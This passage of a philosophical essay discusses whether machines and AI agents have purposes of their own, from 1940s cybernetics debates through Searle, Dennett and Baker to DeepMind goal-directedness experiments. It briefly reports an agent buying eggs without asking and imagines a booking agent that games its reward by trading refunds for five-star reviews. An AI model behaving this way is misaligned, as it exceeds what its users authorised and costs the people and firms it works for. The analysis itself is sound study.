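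This answer does not explain how someone can search for a thing that isn't there. A person can spend an evening looking for keys that are at the office, even though the keys send no signals. A torpedo in an empty sea has no signal from a target to correct its course by. An AI agent looking for a refundable room in a town that has none is more like the person, since it can check one hotel after another for something that does not exist. Explaining this requires some record of what the agent is looking for, and negative feedback from a target cannot provide one. The objection therefore still holds, and the 1943 account is too narrow to cover everything that people ordinarily call pursuing a goal.

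*The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, opens with a passage in which Rosenblueth and Wiener describe a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a person or a set of sensors and mechanical controls is driving. It makes almost no difference to the man, who has to predict the car's path and jump either way. Galison similarly writes that a skipper dodging a homing torpedo could be excused for thinking that it was "trying" to kill him.

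In a rejoinder the same year, Taylor conceded that he had not given his own account of purpose, and offered one in which someone's behaviour is purposeful when they want something and believe the behaviour will help bring it about. The human driver wants the man dead, but nothing in the automatic car wants anything. If the man hides in a shop, the driver may wait outside or give up, while the automatic car may drive into the window. Rosenblueth and Wiener could accept all this and still say that the driver merely behaves in a more complicated way.

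Taylor's account also has a weakness, because it allows for beliefs that the believer has never consciously considered. Taylor says that someone whose chair collapses under them believed it would hold, even if they had never thought about it. But if beliefs don't require conscious thought, it becomes harder to explain why a torpedo doesn't believe that the ship is to its left, so Taylor needs a theory of what makes an internal state a belief.

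Neither side mentioned what the police would do about the car. The police would arrest the driver if there was one, but if sensors and controls were driving, they would look for whoever had set the car on the man. The car could behave identically in both cases, and the police would end up blaming a human being either way.

### Serving a purpose and having one

In 1953 the philosopher Hans Jonas published a critique of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that Wiener had launched under that name in 1948. Jonas's central charge was that its advocates confused serving a purpose with having one. A homing torpedo serves the purpose of the people who launch it. Feedback explains how the torpedo does this, but in Jonas's view it gives no reason to think that the torpedo itself has that purpose.

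Jonas also argued that feedback explains only part of what goes on in an animal. A torpedo has sensors that control its movement. An animal also perceives and moves, but it does so because it wants something, and it wants things because it must keep feeding and breathing to exist. A machine is the same machine when it is switched off, but a living thing that stops all its activity is dead. An animal therefore has something at stake in what it does, while a torpedo does not.

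The first of these arguments is a strong warning about the word "purposeful". Rosenblueth and colleagues set out to describe behaviour, but they could not tell from behaviour alone whose purpose it served. But the distinction between serving a purpose and having one does not by itself prove that a machine has no purposes, because a thing can do both, as a sniffer dog does. To show that a machine only serves, Jonas has to rely on the second argument, about need.

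The second argument fits the torpedo well, since nobody thinks a torpedo cares whether it misses. It is much less clear whether the argument should rule out every possible machine. It makes having a purpose depend on being able to die, so no software could qualify, however it behaved. Anyone who doubts that purposes require a metabolism will want a further reason. In 1960, Wiener and the computer scientist Arthur Samuel debated whether machines merely carry out their makers' intentions.

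### From a gun to an AI agent

A loitering munition is a flying weapon that circles over an area until its sensors find a target, and then dives at it. The Israeli Harpy, for example, searches for radar transmitters. The table compares this kind of weapon with a gun, a homing torpedo and an AI agent such as the one that booked the hotel in Naples.

| | Who fixes the final goal? | Who fixes the particular target? | Who fixes the intermediate steps? | Who fixes the moment to stop? |
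|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun | People | The gunner | The gunner, by aiming | The gunner, until the shot |
| Homing torpedo | People | The crew, though the torpedo may follow another sound | The machine, by turning | Designers, through the fuse and the fuel |
| Loitering munition | People | The machine, within a type and an area that people choose | The machine | People set a time limit, and on some models can call off the attack |
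| AI agent | People, in words that the machine interprets | Often the machine | The machine, including steps that nobody listed | Often the machine, though the user can interrupt |

People hand over more of these decisions to some systems than to others. A crew that fires a torpedo gives up the steering but normally knows which ship it is attacking. A crew that launches a Harpy knows the target will be a radar, but may not know which one or who will be standing next to it. The traveller who uses a booking agent may not know which hotel it will choose, which websites it will visit or when it will treat the task as finished.

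In every row, the final goal comes from people, as defenders of the instrument view would expect, but an AI agent's goal is less precisely specified. A torpedo's designers build its goal into the circuits, so the crew cannot misstate it. An AI agent receives its goal in ordinary language and has to work out what the words cover. Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator to find cheap eggs, and it went on to buy some. An AI agent may also decline a request, which a torpedo cannot do, because its developers trained the underlying model to refuse certain tasks.

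The intermediate steps differ in kind as well as in number. In 1890 the psychologist William James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings drawn toward a magnet press against a card placed in the way and stay there, while Romeo looks for a way over a wall between him and Juliet. A homing torpedo does little better than the filings. It can turn, but it will probably run into a sandbank that lies between it and the ship. An AI agent that finds a website down may try a different site or write a short program to get the same information. Some formal tests of agency check for this ability to change methods when circumstances change. The ability is a better reason than steering to think that "instrument" is an incomplete description.

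Steering alone does not settle whether a missile is an agent, because many simple devices also correct their own errors. *The Engineering of Purpose* explains negative feedback with a flush toilet. When the water in the tank falls, a float falls with it and opens a valve. As the tank refills, the float rises and closes the valve. In the third century BC Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic in Alexandria, used a similar device to keep a water clock accurate. If correcting an error were enough for agency in any demanding sense, a flush toilet would be an agent in that sense. It is perhaps an agent in a minimal sense, and a missile or an AI system can likewise be a minimal agent while also being an instrument.

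Steering doesn't settle who is responsible either, because people can have more control over the target of a weapon that steers than of one that doesn't. A naval mine has no feedback and doesn't steer. It explodes when a ship comes close, so the people who laid it may not know which ship it will sink. A laser-guided bomb uses feedback to steer all the way down, but a person keeps a laser pointed at the target until the bomb hits, and so has more control over where it lands than someone who drops an ordinary bomb.

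Responsibility depends more on the other columns of the table, because they affect what people could foresee and what they could still prevent. This is why debates about the law of autonomous weapons focus on machines that select targets. It is also why accidents such as the shooting down of a British Tornado by an American Patriot missile battery in 2003 raise questions about more than the missile's aim. Giving up the choice of target does not by itself remove people's responsibility. For example, people who lay a mine in a busy shipping lane are to blame partly because they don't know whom it will kill.

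The same holds for the hotel booking. The traveller bound for Rome could have accepted an agent that decided for itself how to use the booking site, as long as it asked which Naples the traveller meant before paying.

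## Whether a machine's purposes can be its own

Jonas thought that a torpedo serves its crew's purpose without having one of its own. Many people believe that this must be true of every machine because people make machines. They argue that designers and users supply every purpose a machine has, and that a purpose supplied by someone else is not the machine's own. If this argument from origin is sound, nobody needs to experiment on AI systems to find out whether they have purposes of their own, because no machine that people could build would have them.

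The claim that a purpose supplied by someone else cannot be one's own looks doubtful when we apply it to people. A couple might have a daughter so that someone will take over the farm, and bring her up to love farming. If she comes to love it, the love is hers, even though her parents planned it. A defender of the claim can reply that the parents were shaping a child who already wanted things, whereas a machine wants nothing until its designers give it a goal. That may be right, but the defender then has to explain what the child has that the machine lacks.

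### Lovelace and Turing

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Lovelace was discussing whether the engine could make discoveries, and said nothing about purposes. But if a machine does only what people order it to do, any purpose it has seems to come from their orders too.

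An essay in The American Scholar applies Lovelace's point to modern computers. Programmers may write in something close to English, but the computer must translate each instruction into operations on ones and zeros before carrying it out. This is true, but it doesn't show that computers have no goals. Someone travelling to Rome wants to get there, even though a list of the neurons that fired in their brain wouldn't mention Rome either.

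In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replied to Lovelace that machines often surprised him. He argued that people can know a machine's rules without knowing what it will do, because nobody sees all the consequences of a fact at once. This is a good answer about discovery, but surprise has little to do with purposes. A pocket calculator can surprise its owner with the product of two long numbers without trying to achieve anything.

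Instead of a program that imitates an adult's mind, Turing proposed writing a much simpler "child machine" and educating it. He expected readers to object that a machine's rules cannot change, since they already describe how it will react to anything that happens to it. He answered that learning changes only lesser rules, and suggested a parallel with the US Constitution. The framers fixed how Congress makes laws, but they did not write the current tax code. Similarly, the person who writes a learning program may not be the author of what it learns to do.

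### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, May 1960), Wiener argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His main example was a program that learned to play checkers.

The simplest game-playing programs scored each possible move with fixed weights. Suppose a program gives 5 points for each piece by which it leads and 1 point for each move open to it. A position with a one-piece lead and two open moves scores 7, and one with no lead and six open moves scores 6, so the program chooses the position with the extra piece. A learning program also uses finished games to calculate which weights would have best matched the games that were won. If it lowers the value of a piece to 3, the scores become 5 and 6, and it chooses the position with more open moves.

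Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, game-playing programs could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. People had chosen the factors the programs weighed, but he thought the programs' weights and tactics were original, and that their makers no longer completely controlled the programs.

Wiener worried about what would happen when people could not keep up with their machines. In one example, a bottle factory runs on a program that maximises productivity. Unsaleable bottles may bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener advised people to make sure, before they start such a machine, that they have given it the aim they actually want.

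Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* quotes him as saying that a machine "does not possess a will" and that nothing comes out of it that people did not put in, except when it malfunctions. He said the intentions it seems to have are either those the programmer specified in advance or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. Samuel argued that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

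The two men disagreed less about purposes than Samuel's tone suggests. In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) quoted Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines were not those of "an independent will and purpose" but of human stupidity in material form. Samuel thought this still valid and described Wiener's later fears as almost paranoid. But the bottle factory fits the 1952 view, because people gave the factory a stupid purpose. In 1960 Wiener added that a purpose can come entirely from people and still lead to results that they did not foresee and cannot stop in time. So even if Samuel was right about where a machine's purposes come from, that would not show that anyone controls the machine.

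Samuel's exception for malfunctions is also a problem. Neither Geoffrey Fowler nor OpenAI wanted Operator to buy eggs without asking, so nobody had put that purchase into the machine. No part had broken, and the computers carried out every calculation correctly, though Samuel could still call the purchase a malfunction. But if "malfunction" covers anything a machine does that its makers did not intend, nothing could count as evidence against his claim.

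### Original and derived intentionality

The philosopher John Searle drew a distinction about intentionality that makes the argument from origin more precise. Intentionality is the property of being about something, which is different from intending to act. Otto's belief that the museum is on 53rd Street has intentionality because it is about the museum.

Searle holds that thoughts have original intentionality, meaning they are about things in their own right, while a shopping list has only derived intentionality. The word "milk" on the list is about milk because people use it that way, and if everyone forgot how to read, it would be just a mark on paper. In Searle's view, the symbols in a computer also have only derived intentionality, because what they are about depends on the people who program and use the computer.

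This affects purposes because a goal also has to be about something. Suppose an AI agent is looking for a refundable room. If its record of what it is looking for is about such a room only because people interpret it that way, then the agent's goal also derives from people.

The distinction is persuasive for simple devices. An encyclopedia is about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it for readers. A computer that uses the encyclopedia to answer typed questions still seems to be a tool, and its answers seem to mean something only to the people who read them. The same appears to hold for a chess program, although its goal is to beat the person using it. Dennett, who sets out examples like these, says they have convinced many people but are not really an argument. They leave open whether a more capable machine might be different.

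### Dennett's vending machine and robot

Dennett's reply to Searle begins with a soft-drink machine in the United States that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a particular internal state, and it delivers a drink. If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, we say the machine has made a mistake. This is a mistake only because the owner wants quarters, not because of anything inside the machine.

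Dennett then imagines someone moving the machine to Panama. Panama's quarter-balboa coins from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as US quarters, so the machine accepts them. If the local drinks company installed the machine to accept these coins, the state it enters when it accepts one now means that someone has inserted a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a fake. The state's meaning has changed without any change to the machine. Searle's allies readily accept this. When Dennett proposed discussing a machine of this kind, the philosopher Jerry Fodor told him that it was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality.

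Next, Dennett asks us to suppose that someone wants to see the twenty-fifth century and will sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for about 400 years, and no relative will live long enough to provide them. A fixed building could not move if someone decided to put a road through it, so the owner builds a giant robot to carry the capsule. The robot has to find fuel, recognise danger and make plans that its owner cannot check. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may also have to compete with their robots for supplies or form alliances with them.

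Such a robot would set itself further goals, and some of its projects might last a century. Another robot might persuade it to abandon its owner. Yet people who think artefacts have only derived intentionality must say that the robot never really plans or decides anything, because all its purposes derive from those of the person in the capsule.

Dennett then points out that the robot closely resembles a human being. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot look for food or run from a lion, but genes that help build bodies that do these things tend to leave more copies. People feel hunger and fear because these feelings helped earlier genes survive, just as the robot searches for fuel because doing so helps the sleeper survive. People can also act against the interests of their genes, for instance by deciding not to have children,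 much as the robot can desert its owner. If the robot's purposes are derived because of its origin, then people's purposes are derived for the same reason.

Dennett accepts this conclusion. He thinks human intentionality is real but derived from natural selection rather than original. On this view, people are vastly more complicated than the vending machine, but there is no deeper fact about what their thoughts mean than about what the machine's states mean. The robot's purposes are still only derived, but that does not distinguish it from people. Dennett comes close to embracing the idea that people are as mechanical as machines, which Samuel had considered too absurd to need an answer.

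Dennett himself raises an obvious difference between the two cases. The sleeper wants to survive, while genes want nothing and natural selection plans nothing. He replies that selection can still favour a design for one reason rather than another. Hearts spread because they circulate blood, not because of the sound they make. Selection can therefore give a heart a purpose without anyone having thought of one.

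### Objections to Dennett

In *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006), Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject Dennett's account of human thought. They attribute four claims to him: that humans lack original intentionality, that humans have only the derived kind, that there is no distinction between the two, and that original intentionality does not exist. They argue that he fails to establish any of these claims for the contents of thoughts. The third claim is also hard to reconcile with the first two, because if there is no distinction, it makes little sense to say that humans have only one of the two kinds.

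Adams and Aizawa think that street signs and sentences get their meaning from thoughts. If thoughts got their meaning from language instead, then language would have original meaning, so original meaning would still exist. They also say that even if people are born with some representations, these are not representations for the genes, because the person uses them, for example as a mental map, and the genes don't.

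That seems a good reason to deny that human thoughts borrow their meaning from genes. But the owner asleep in the capsule doesn't consult the robot's map either. The robot uses the map to find fuel, and would keep doing so even if the owner had died in the first year. So if the reply works for people, it may well work for the robot. Searle's allies could say that the map's meaning is still derived because a person meant the robot to have a map. But the daughter's love of farming is her own, even though her parents meant her to have it.

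It is also unclear how much the distinction matters. In *The holy grail of cognitivism*, Menary (2010) notes that Adams and Aizawa concede that derived and underived representations differ only in how they got their content, and he concludes that the distinction is unimportant for understanding thought. If he is right, an AI agent's record of what it is looking for could guide its search just as a person's thought would, wherever the record's content came from.

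In *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Nanay (2006) attacks the comparison between evolution and design. One of his objections comes from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argues that selection only removes organisms and doesn't create their traits. Suppose an animal has two offspring, and a mutation gives one of them sharper teeth. The blunt-toothed brother dies, and the sharp-toothed sibling has a daughter with sharp teeth. Mutation and inheritance explain the daughter's teeth, but her uncle's death doesn't, because she would have had the same teeth if he had lived. Others reply that selection over many generations affects which mutations can build on one another. Nanay sides with them elsewhere, but points out that Dennett has to assume they are right.

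Nanay's other objection would apply even then. He says that the programmer's design is enough to explain a computer's function. To explain a heart's function by natural selection, we would have to say that hearts were selected for pumping blood in the past, that this organ is a heart, and that its function is therefore to pump blood. We would then need to say what makes the organ a heart. Shape cannot be the criterion, because fish and mammals have very different hearts and some hearts are malformed. Common descent cannot be either, since an eagle's wing descends from the same limb as an ancient amphibian's foreleg, which is not a wing. Defining hearts as organs with the function of pumping blood would be circular, because the function is what we were trying to explain.

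The objection may prove too much. If it is sound, selection cannot explain why hearts have the function of pumping blood, and many philosophers of biology think it does. Nanay claims only that Dennett cannot put people and computers on the same level without looking at how computers work. He says his argument does not show that computers cannot think, or even that their intentionality differs from ours.

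The argument from origin also faces a simpler objection that doesn't depend on evolution. Many religious people believe that God designed human beings for a purpose, yet they don't conclude that their desire for lunch is God's rather than their own. Some would explain that God also gave people souls or free will. But then the important difference between people and machines is the soul or free will, not the fact that machines have designers.

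### Baker's argument that computers can't act

The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker looked for an important difference of this kind. Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argues as follows:

1. To be an agent, a thing must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, it must have a first-person perspective that cannot be reduced to anything else.
3. Machines lack such a perspective.

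It follows that machines are not agents. Baker treats the first premise as true by definition. For the second, she relies on the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda, who held that to intend to do something is to think and endorse a thought such as "I shall do it". The thought need not be in words, but it must be about oneself as oneself.

Baker explains what this means with a story about a New York millionaire, J. Johnson, who forgets who he is after kidnappers hit him on the head. He barely earns a living on a sheep farm in Vermont until he wins the state lottery. He then reads in a newspaper that the missing millionaire J. Johnson has lost everything. He now believes that he himself is rich, but not that J. Johnson is rich. Thinking "I am rich" must therefore be different from thinking that a person with a certain name or description is rich. In the same way, Oedipus could order a search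 for the killer of Laius without realising that he was the killer.

Baker argues that a computer has nothing like this. It can print "I", but the word works only as another name for the computer. One could build a computer that gave correct answers about itself in the third person, yet treated every question about "you" as a question about a different machine. A person who complains of heartburn may be having a heart attack, but cannot be mistaken about whose chest hurts. Baker compares a computer that scans itself to a self-defrosting refrigerator, where "self" means only that the refrigerator being defrosted happens to be the one doing the defrosting.

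Baker adds that programmers could not supply the missing first-person perspective, because no rule leads from facts about someone to the realisation "that's me". Oedipus knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he did not realise that he was Laius's killer. If machines cannot form intentions, she says, they cannot lie, make promises, try to avoid mistakes or be malevolent, and a computer "can never have a will of its own".

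This is a better argument than the argument from origin, because it rests on something that people have and machines supposedly lack. But Baker's evidence for the third premise looks weaker now than it did in 1981. She says that better hardware would justify ascribing a first-person perspective only if computers could be in situations like J. Johnson's. Suppose a company runs twenty copies of an AI agent, and a shared log records that agent 14 has spent its budget. Agent 14 reads the log but doesn't know its own number, so it keeps buying. Then it finds its number in a settings file and stops. Knowing that agent 14 had spent its budget didn't change what it did until it could connect agent 14 with the purchases it was making.

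Baker could reply that the agent has only matched two numbers and has no "I" for the discovery to be about. That may be true, but the case has the structure she asked for, so she would need a further reason to treat the agent differently from J. Johnson. She also says that no list of observable conditions could prove that something has a first-person perspective. If so, no test of behaviour could establish that a machine had one.

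### Berkich's reply and the Mars rovers

Baker later changed her account in a way that matters for machines. According to *Machine Intentions* (Berkich, 2018), she came to distinguish a rudimentary first-person perspective from a robust one. A dog has the rudimentary kind. When it wants a bone and remembers burying one, it digs in that spot, reasoning from its own position in the world without any concept of itself. Human infants have this perspective too, and it is enough for minimal agency. A robust perspective, which only persons have, includes the ability to think of oneself as oneself.

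Baker, one of the best-known critics of machine agency, also wrote in 2008 that artefacts are not inferior to natural objects just because people make them for a purpose. She mentioned computer programs that mutate and reproduce, rats that people steer with implanted electrodes, and engineered viruses that kill cancer cells. She doubted that it mattered whether such things counted as artefacts or natural objects.

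Berkich, a former student of hers, argues that the 1981 argument sets too high a standard even for people. He prefers Donald Davidson's account of intention, in which someone boards a plane intending to reach London if they favour going there, believe that boarding will get them there, and board because of this attitude and belief. The attitude and belief must also cause the result in the right way. Berkich describes a man who wants to go to London, England, and boards a plane marked "London" that is bound for London, Ontario. A hijacker then diverts it to England, so the man gets what he wanted only by luck.

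Davidson's account does not mention thinking "I shall". Baker could object that the traveller must still believe that boarding will get *him* to London. Berkich answers that the belief has to be about the traveller, but the traveller doesn't have to think of himself as "I". A marker showing the user's position on a map might be enough.

He also describes a caveman called Thog who sees a sabre-toothed tiger and climbs a tree. If Thog first had to think "I shall climb this tree", the tiger would probably catch him. This example is less convincing, because Baker had already said that intentions need not be in words. Baker's own example of the dog is better.

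Berkich also complains that Baker's idea of programming is too narrow. He compares programming as Baker sees it to a wind-up toy car that follows a route cut into a notched disc, where whoever cuts the notches decides everything the car does. But some machines sense their surroundings and adjust, some learn by trial and error, and some programs write other programs. Engineers also evolve programs by making random changes to many copies and keeping those that work best. This can produce a program that does its job although nobody knows how, and Berkich says such a program, strictly speaking, has no programmer.

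His main example is Spirit and Opportunity, two rovers that NASA landed on Mars in 2004. Mission control told a rover where to go, and the rover mapped the ground, compared possible routes for obstacles and slopes, and chose one. Berkich thinks this comes close to intention in Davidson's sense, although of the crudest kind. He admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and attitudes. Davidson denied that animals have beliefs, so he would very likely have denied that a rover has them.

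The rovers are a reasonable answer to Baker, but not to Samuel. Mission control chose the destination, and choosing a path around a rock is the sort of "subsidiary" intention that Samuel allowed. An answer to him would require a machine with an aim that does not follow from anything people told it to do.

### What training adds

Modern AI systems are more likely to have such an aim, because nobody writes a trained network's dispositions line by line. Lovelace's remark still applies to the network's arithmetic, since programmers know how to order a computer to multiply, but not to much of what the network does. Nobody knew how to order a computer to find a faster method for 3-SAT, for example.

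Suppose developers want a booking agent to please travellers, so they train it by rewarding it whenever a customer leaves a five-star review. If pleasing travellers is the only way to get those reviews during training, an agent that has learned to get them by any available means will score just as well. After release, the agent discovers that it can offer refunds in return for five-star reviews, and starts doing so. Neither the developers nor the travel company paying for the refunds wanted this. Researchers have found real trained systems that acquired goals their developers did not intend.

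The scoring rule cannot by itself explain why this agent went after reviews, because the rule was equally compatible with an agent that tried to please travellers. Samuel's defenders could point out that people specified the rule, but the rest of the explanation lies in the details of the data and the training, which nobody chose with this goal in mind. It is therefore false that people supplied every purpose of such a system, unless "supplied" means only that they set the process going, as parents do with their children's purposes.

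Some believers in original intentionality have thought that a machine could acquire it by learning. Fred Dretske, who shared Searle's view of existing computers, told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but could not be created with it. Engineers assign a machine the functions they plan for it, but when the machine learns from its surroundings, its internal states may come to be about things in their own right. Fodor objected that there is no sharp point at which learning stops and the meaning of a state becomes fixed. Many language models do have a fairly sharp point at which learning stops, because developers stop adjusting the models' parameters before release.

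Dretske also faces the problem that, even if everyone knows when learning ended, there may be no fact about exactly what the system learned. Before the booking agent has any chance to offer refunds, for example, nothing may settle whether its goal is satisfied travellers or five-star reviews. The same problem arises for the vending machine, which cannot tell a quarter from a quarter-balboa. For the agent, though, researchers can often find out more by separating the two outcomes and watching which one it pursues.

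Training also resembles breeding. For generations, shepherds have deliberately bred border collies to be good at herding. A collie that rounds up the children at a birthday party is acting on an urge that breeders selected for, but no breeder wanted it to herd there, and the urge is plainly the dog's own. So a purpose can belong to an animal even if people deliberately selected for it.

A disposition that nobody planned isn't necessarily the machine's own purpose. Nobody plans the course of a river, and rivers have no purposes. Training removes one reason for saying that an AI system's goals are borrowed from people, but it doesn't show that the system has goals in the way a collie does.

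### Consciousness and having something at stake

We can see which objections to machine purposes depend on origin by imagining a robot without a designer. Suppose a tornado in a scrapyard assembled an exact copy of the robot that guards the sleeper, with a similar capsule inside. Nobody would have given this robot any purpose. If origin alone settled the question, the copy might have purposes of its own while the factory-built robot did not, which is very hard to believe when the two have the same parts and behave identically.

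Davidson held that an accidental copy of a person would at first have no thoughts, because thoughts require past dealings with the things they are about, and the copy has had none. This requirement does not depend on who made the copy, and a machine with a long enough history of its own might meet it.

People who believe that neither robot has purposes often think that purposes require consciousness. The farmer's daughter enjoys farming and would miss it, and the collie is visibly frustrated when shut indoors. If wanting something requires feelings of this kind, a machine without feelings doesn't want anything, however cleverly it plans. Berkich does not refute this objection. He tries to show that intentions do not require consciousness, but he thinks it would be "daft" at this point for a roboticist to claim that being her robot feels like anything.

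But people keep many of their purposes while they feel nothing. A student in dreamless sleep still intends to finish her degree. Someone who thinks purposes require feeling can reply that she will feel something about it when she wakes up, which a machine may never do. This reply is plausible, but it makes the case against machines depend on whether they are conscious, and there is no accepted test for that. A language model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence either way, because it learned to talk about feelings from text written by people who have them.

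Jonas objected that a machine, unlike an animal, has nothing at stake. An operator can stop an AI agent halfway through a booking, restart it next week or run ten copies of it, and it is hard to say what the agent would lose. Dennett's robot is a harder case for Jonas because it must find fuel or stop for good. Jonas could reply that only the sleeper inside it would be worse off if it stopped. But this assumes that the robot doesn't care about continuing, which depends on whether it can want anything.

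Having something at stake is also less closely tied to particular purposes than Jonas's examples suggest. People pursue many aims that do nothing to keep them alive, and some die for them. Perhaps need explains why there are creatures with purposes but isn't part of what a purpose is.

The best remaining objections are based on consciousness and on having something at stake, but they lack the breadth that made the argument from origin attractive. They do not rule out purposes for every machine people could build, because they would not apply to one that felt something or had something to lose. They also do not count against goals in the modest sense, in which a system changes its methods to bring about a particular outcome. Researchers can test for those goals without knowing whether the system feels anything.

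## Experiments on whether AI systems pursue goals

To test for goals in this modest sense, researchers need a definition precise enough to apply to an unfamiliar machine. Two groups of computer scientists, most of them at the AI laboratory DeepMind, have proposed such definitions, but the definitions give different results for some of the systems that matter most for the instrument view.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

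Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's predictive test for beliefs and desires into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs and actions, then compares two explanations. Either the system is a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs, or it is an agent, which usually takes the best available action for reaching some goal. The observer calculates how probable the recorded behaviour is under each explanation, averaging over many possible rules for a device and many possible goals for an agent. If the observer starts with no preference between the explanations, the probability that the system is an agent is A / (A + D), where A and D are the probabilities of the behaviour under the agent and device explanations.

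Orseau and colleagues tested whether a triangle's path through a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons was better explained by an agent pursuing a goal or a device following a rule. The device's rule could depend only on the triangle's last move and what was in the square ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable on the agent explanation, so the probability of an agent was 99.9%. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times as probable on the device explanation. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, so a system can pass this test while pursuing its goal badly.

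A telescope is clearly a device on this test. The laws of optics are enough to predict its image, and assuming that it wants to show Jupiter would not improve the prediction. A homing torpedo is a borderline case, like the thermostat that Orseau and colleagues discuss. The rule "turn toward the louder microphone" and the goal "reach the source of the noise" are about equally simple and predict much the same path.

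An AI agent's behavior is usually easier to predict by assuming it has a goal than by describing it as a fixed rule. The paper gives a comparable example, the network that proposed moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Describing the network as a fixed rule takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is a short description from which a reader can predict a great deal. Similarly, a reader can predict a great deal about a booking agent from the short description "it is looking for a refundable room".

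A defender of the instrument view can accept all this. The test measures how useful it is to describe a system by its goals, and Orseau and colleagues say that the result depends partly on what the observer already knows. The goal that best predicts the booking agent's behaviour may also be exactly the one the traveller typed.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, meaning their rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world in a different way. The paper argues that a test based only on what a system actually does could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe. Under the proposed definition, the rock is not an agent because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

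Their main example is a mouse on an icy strip of three squares. The mouse starts in the middle and sets off left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Setting off to the right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and setting off to the left finds it with probability 0.30. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that has learned about the change will then set off to the left to end up on the right, and this change of policy is the evidence that it is after the cheese.

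A homing torpedo fails this test. If a mechanic connects the rudder backwards, each correction increases the error by half instead of halving it. An error of 10 degrees grows to 15 and then 22.5, but the torpedo keeps steering by the same rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat also fails the test, using the case of a heater that has started to cool the room. But they add that designers who knew about the change would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that makes them. This makes the instrument view precise for such devices, because people are the part of the system that adapts.

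It is less clear whether AI agents pass the test. Kenton and colleagues say that a program trained by reinforcement learning generally fails it once training ends, because its policy no longer changes. By that reasoning, AlphaGo's network would be a device, although it clearly counts as an agent under the earlier test. A language model's parameters also stay fixed while it works, but if the "next" button on a hotel site starts going back a page, an AI agent using the model can read the result and use a different link.

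It seems too strict to say that the agent's policy stayed the same just because its fixed parameters already determined what it would do after reading such a page. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because it is easy to tell a person, in words, that their actions now have different effects, and it is just as easy to tell a language model this.

| | Is it easier to predict from a goal than from a fixed rule? | Would it act differently if its actions had different effects? |
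|---|---|---|
| Telescope | No | No, but its maker would |
| Homing torpedo | Borderline | No, but its designers would |
| AI agent | Usually | Often, if it can read about the change |

### How much of their ability models use

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

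(actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score).

A model that does its best gets 1, even if its best is poor, and one that acts at random gets 0.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. With four blocks, a tower of two chosen at random averages 15 centimetres, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17. Suppose a model can measure the blocks well enough to average 16.8, but its towers average 15.9. It has gained 0.9 centimetres over random choice when it could have gained 1.8, so its goal-directedness is 0.5.

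The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the error. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of one block, to find out how well it could measure. They then simulated the towers it would have built if it had measured that well throughout. Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers while the program randomly changed a fifth of its actions and sometimes inserted passages from Wikipedia as a distraction. A final task combined all of this with measuring.

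The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure them again, but went ahead without doing so. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" somewhat improved the towers it built, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

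The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Everitt and colleagues also checked whether the models did worse only because the larger tasks involved more text. They led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, and the models generally did better than when they had to organise the steps themselves.

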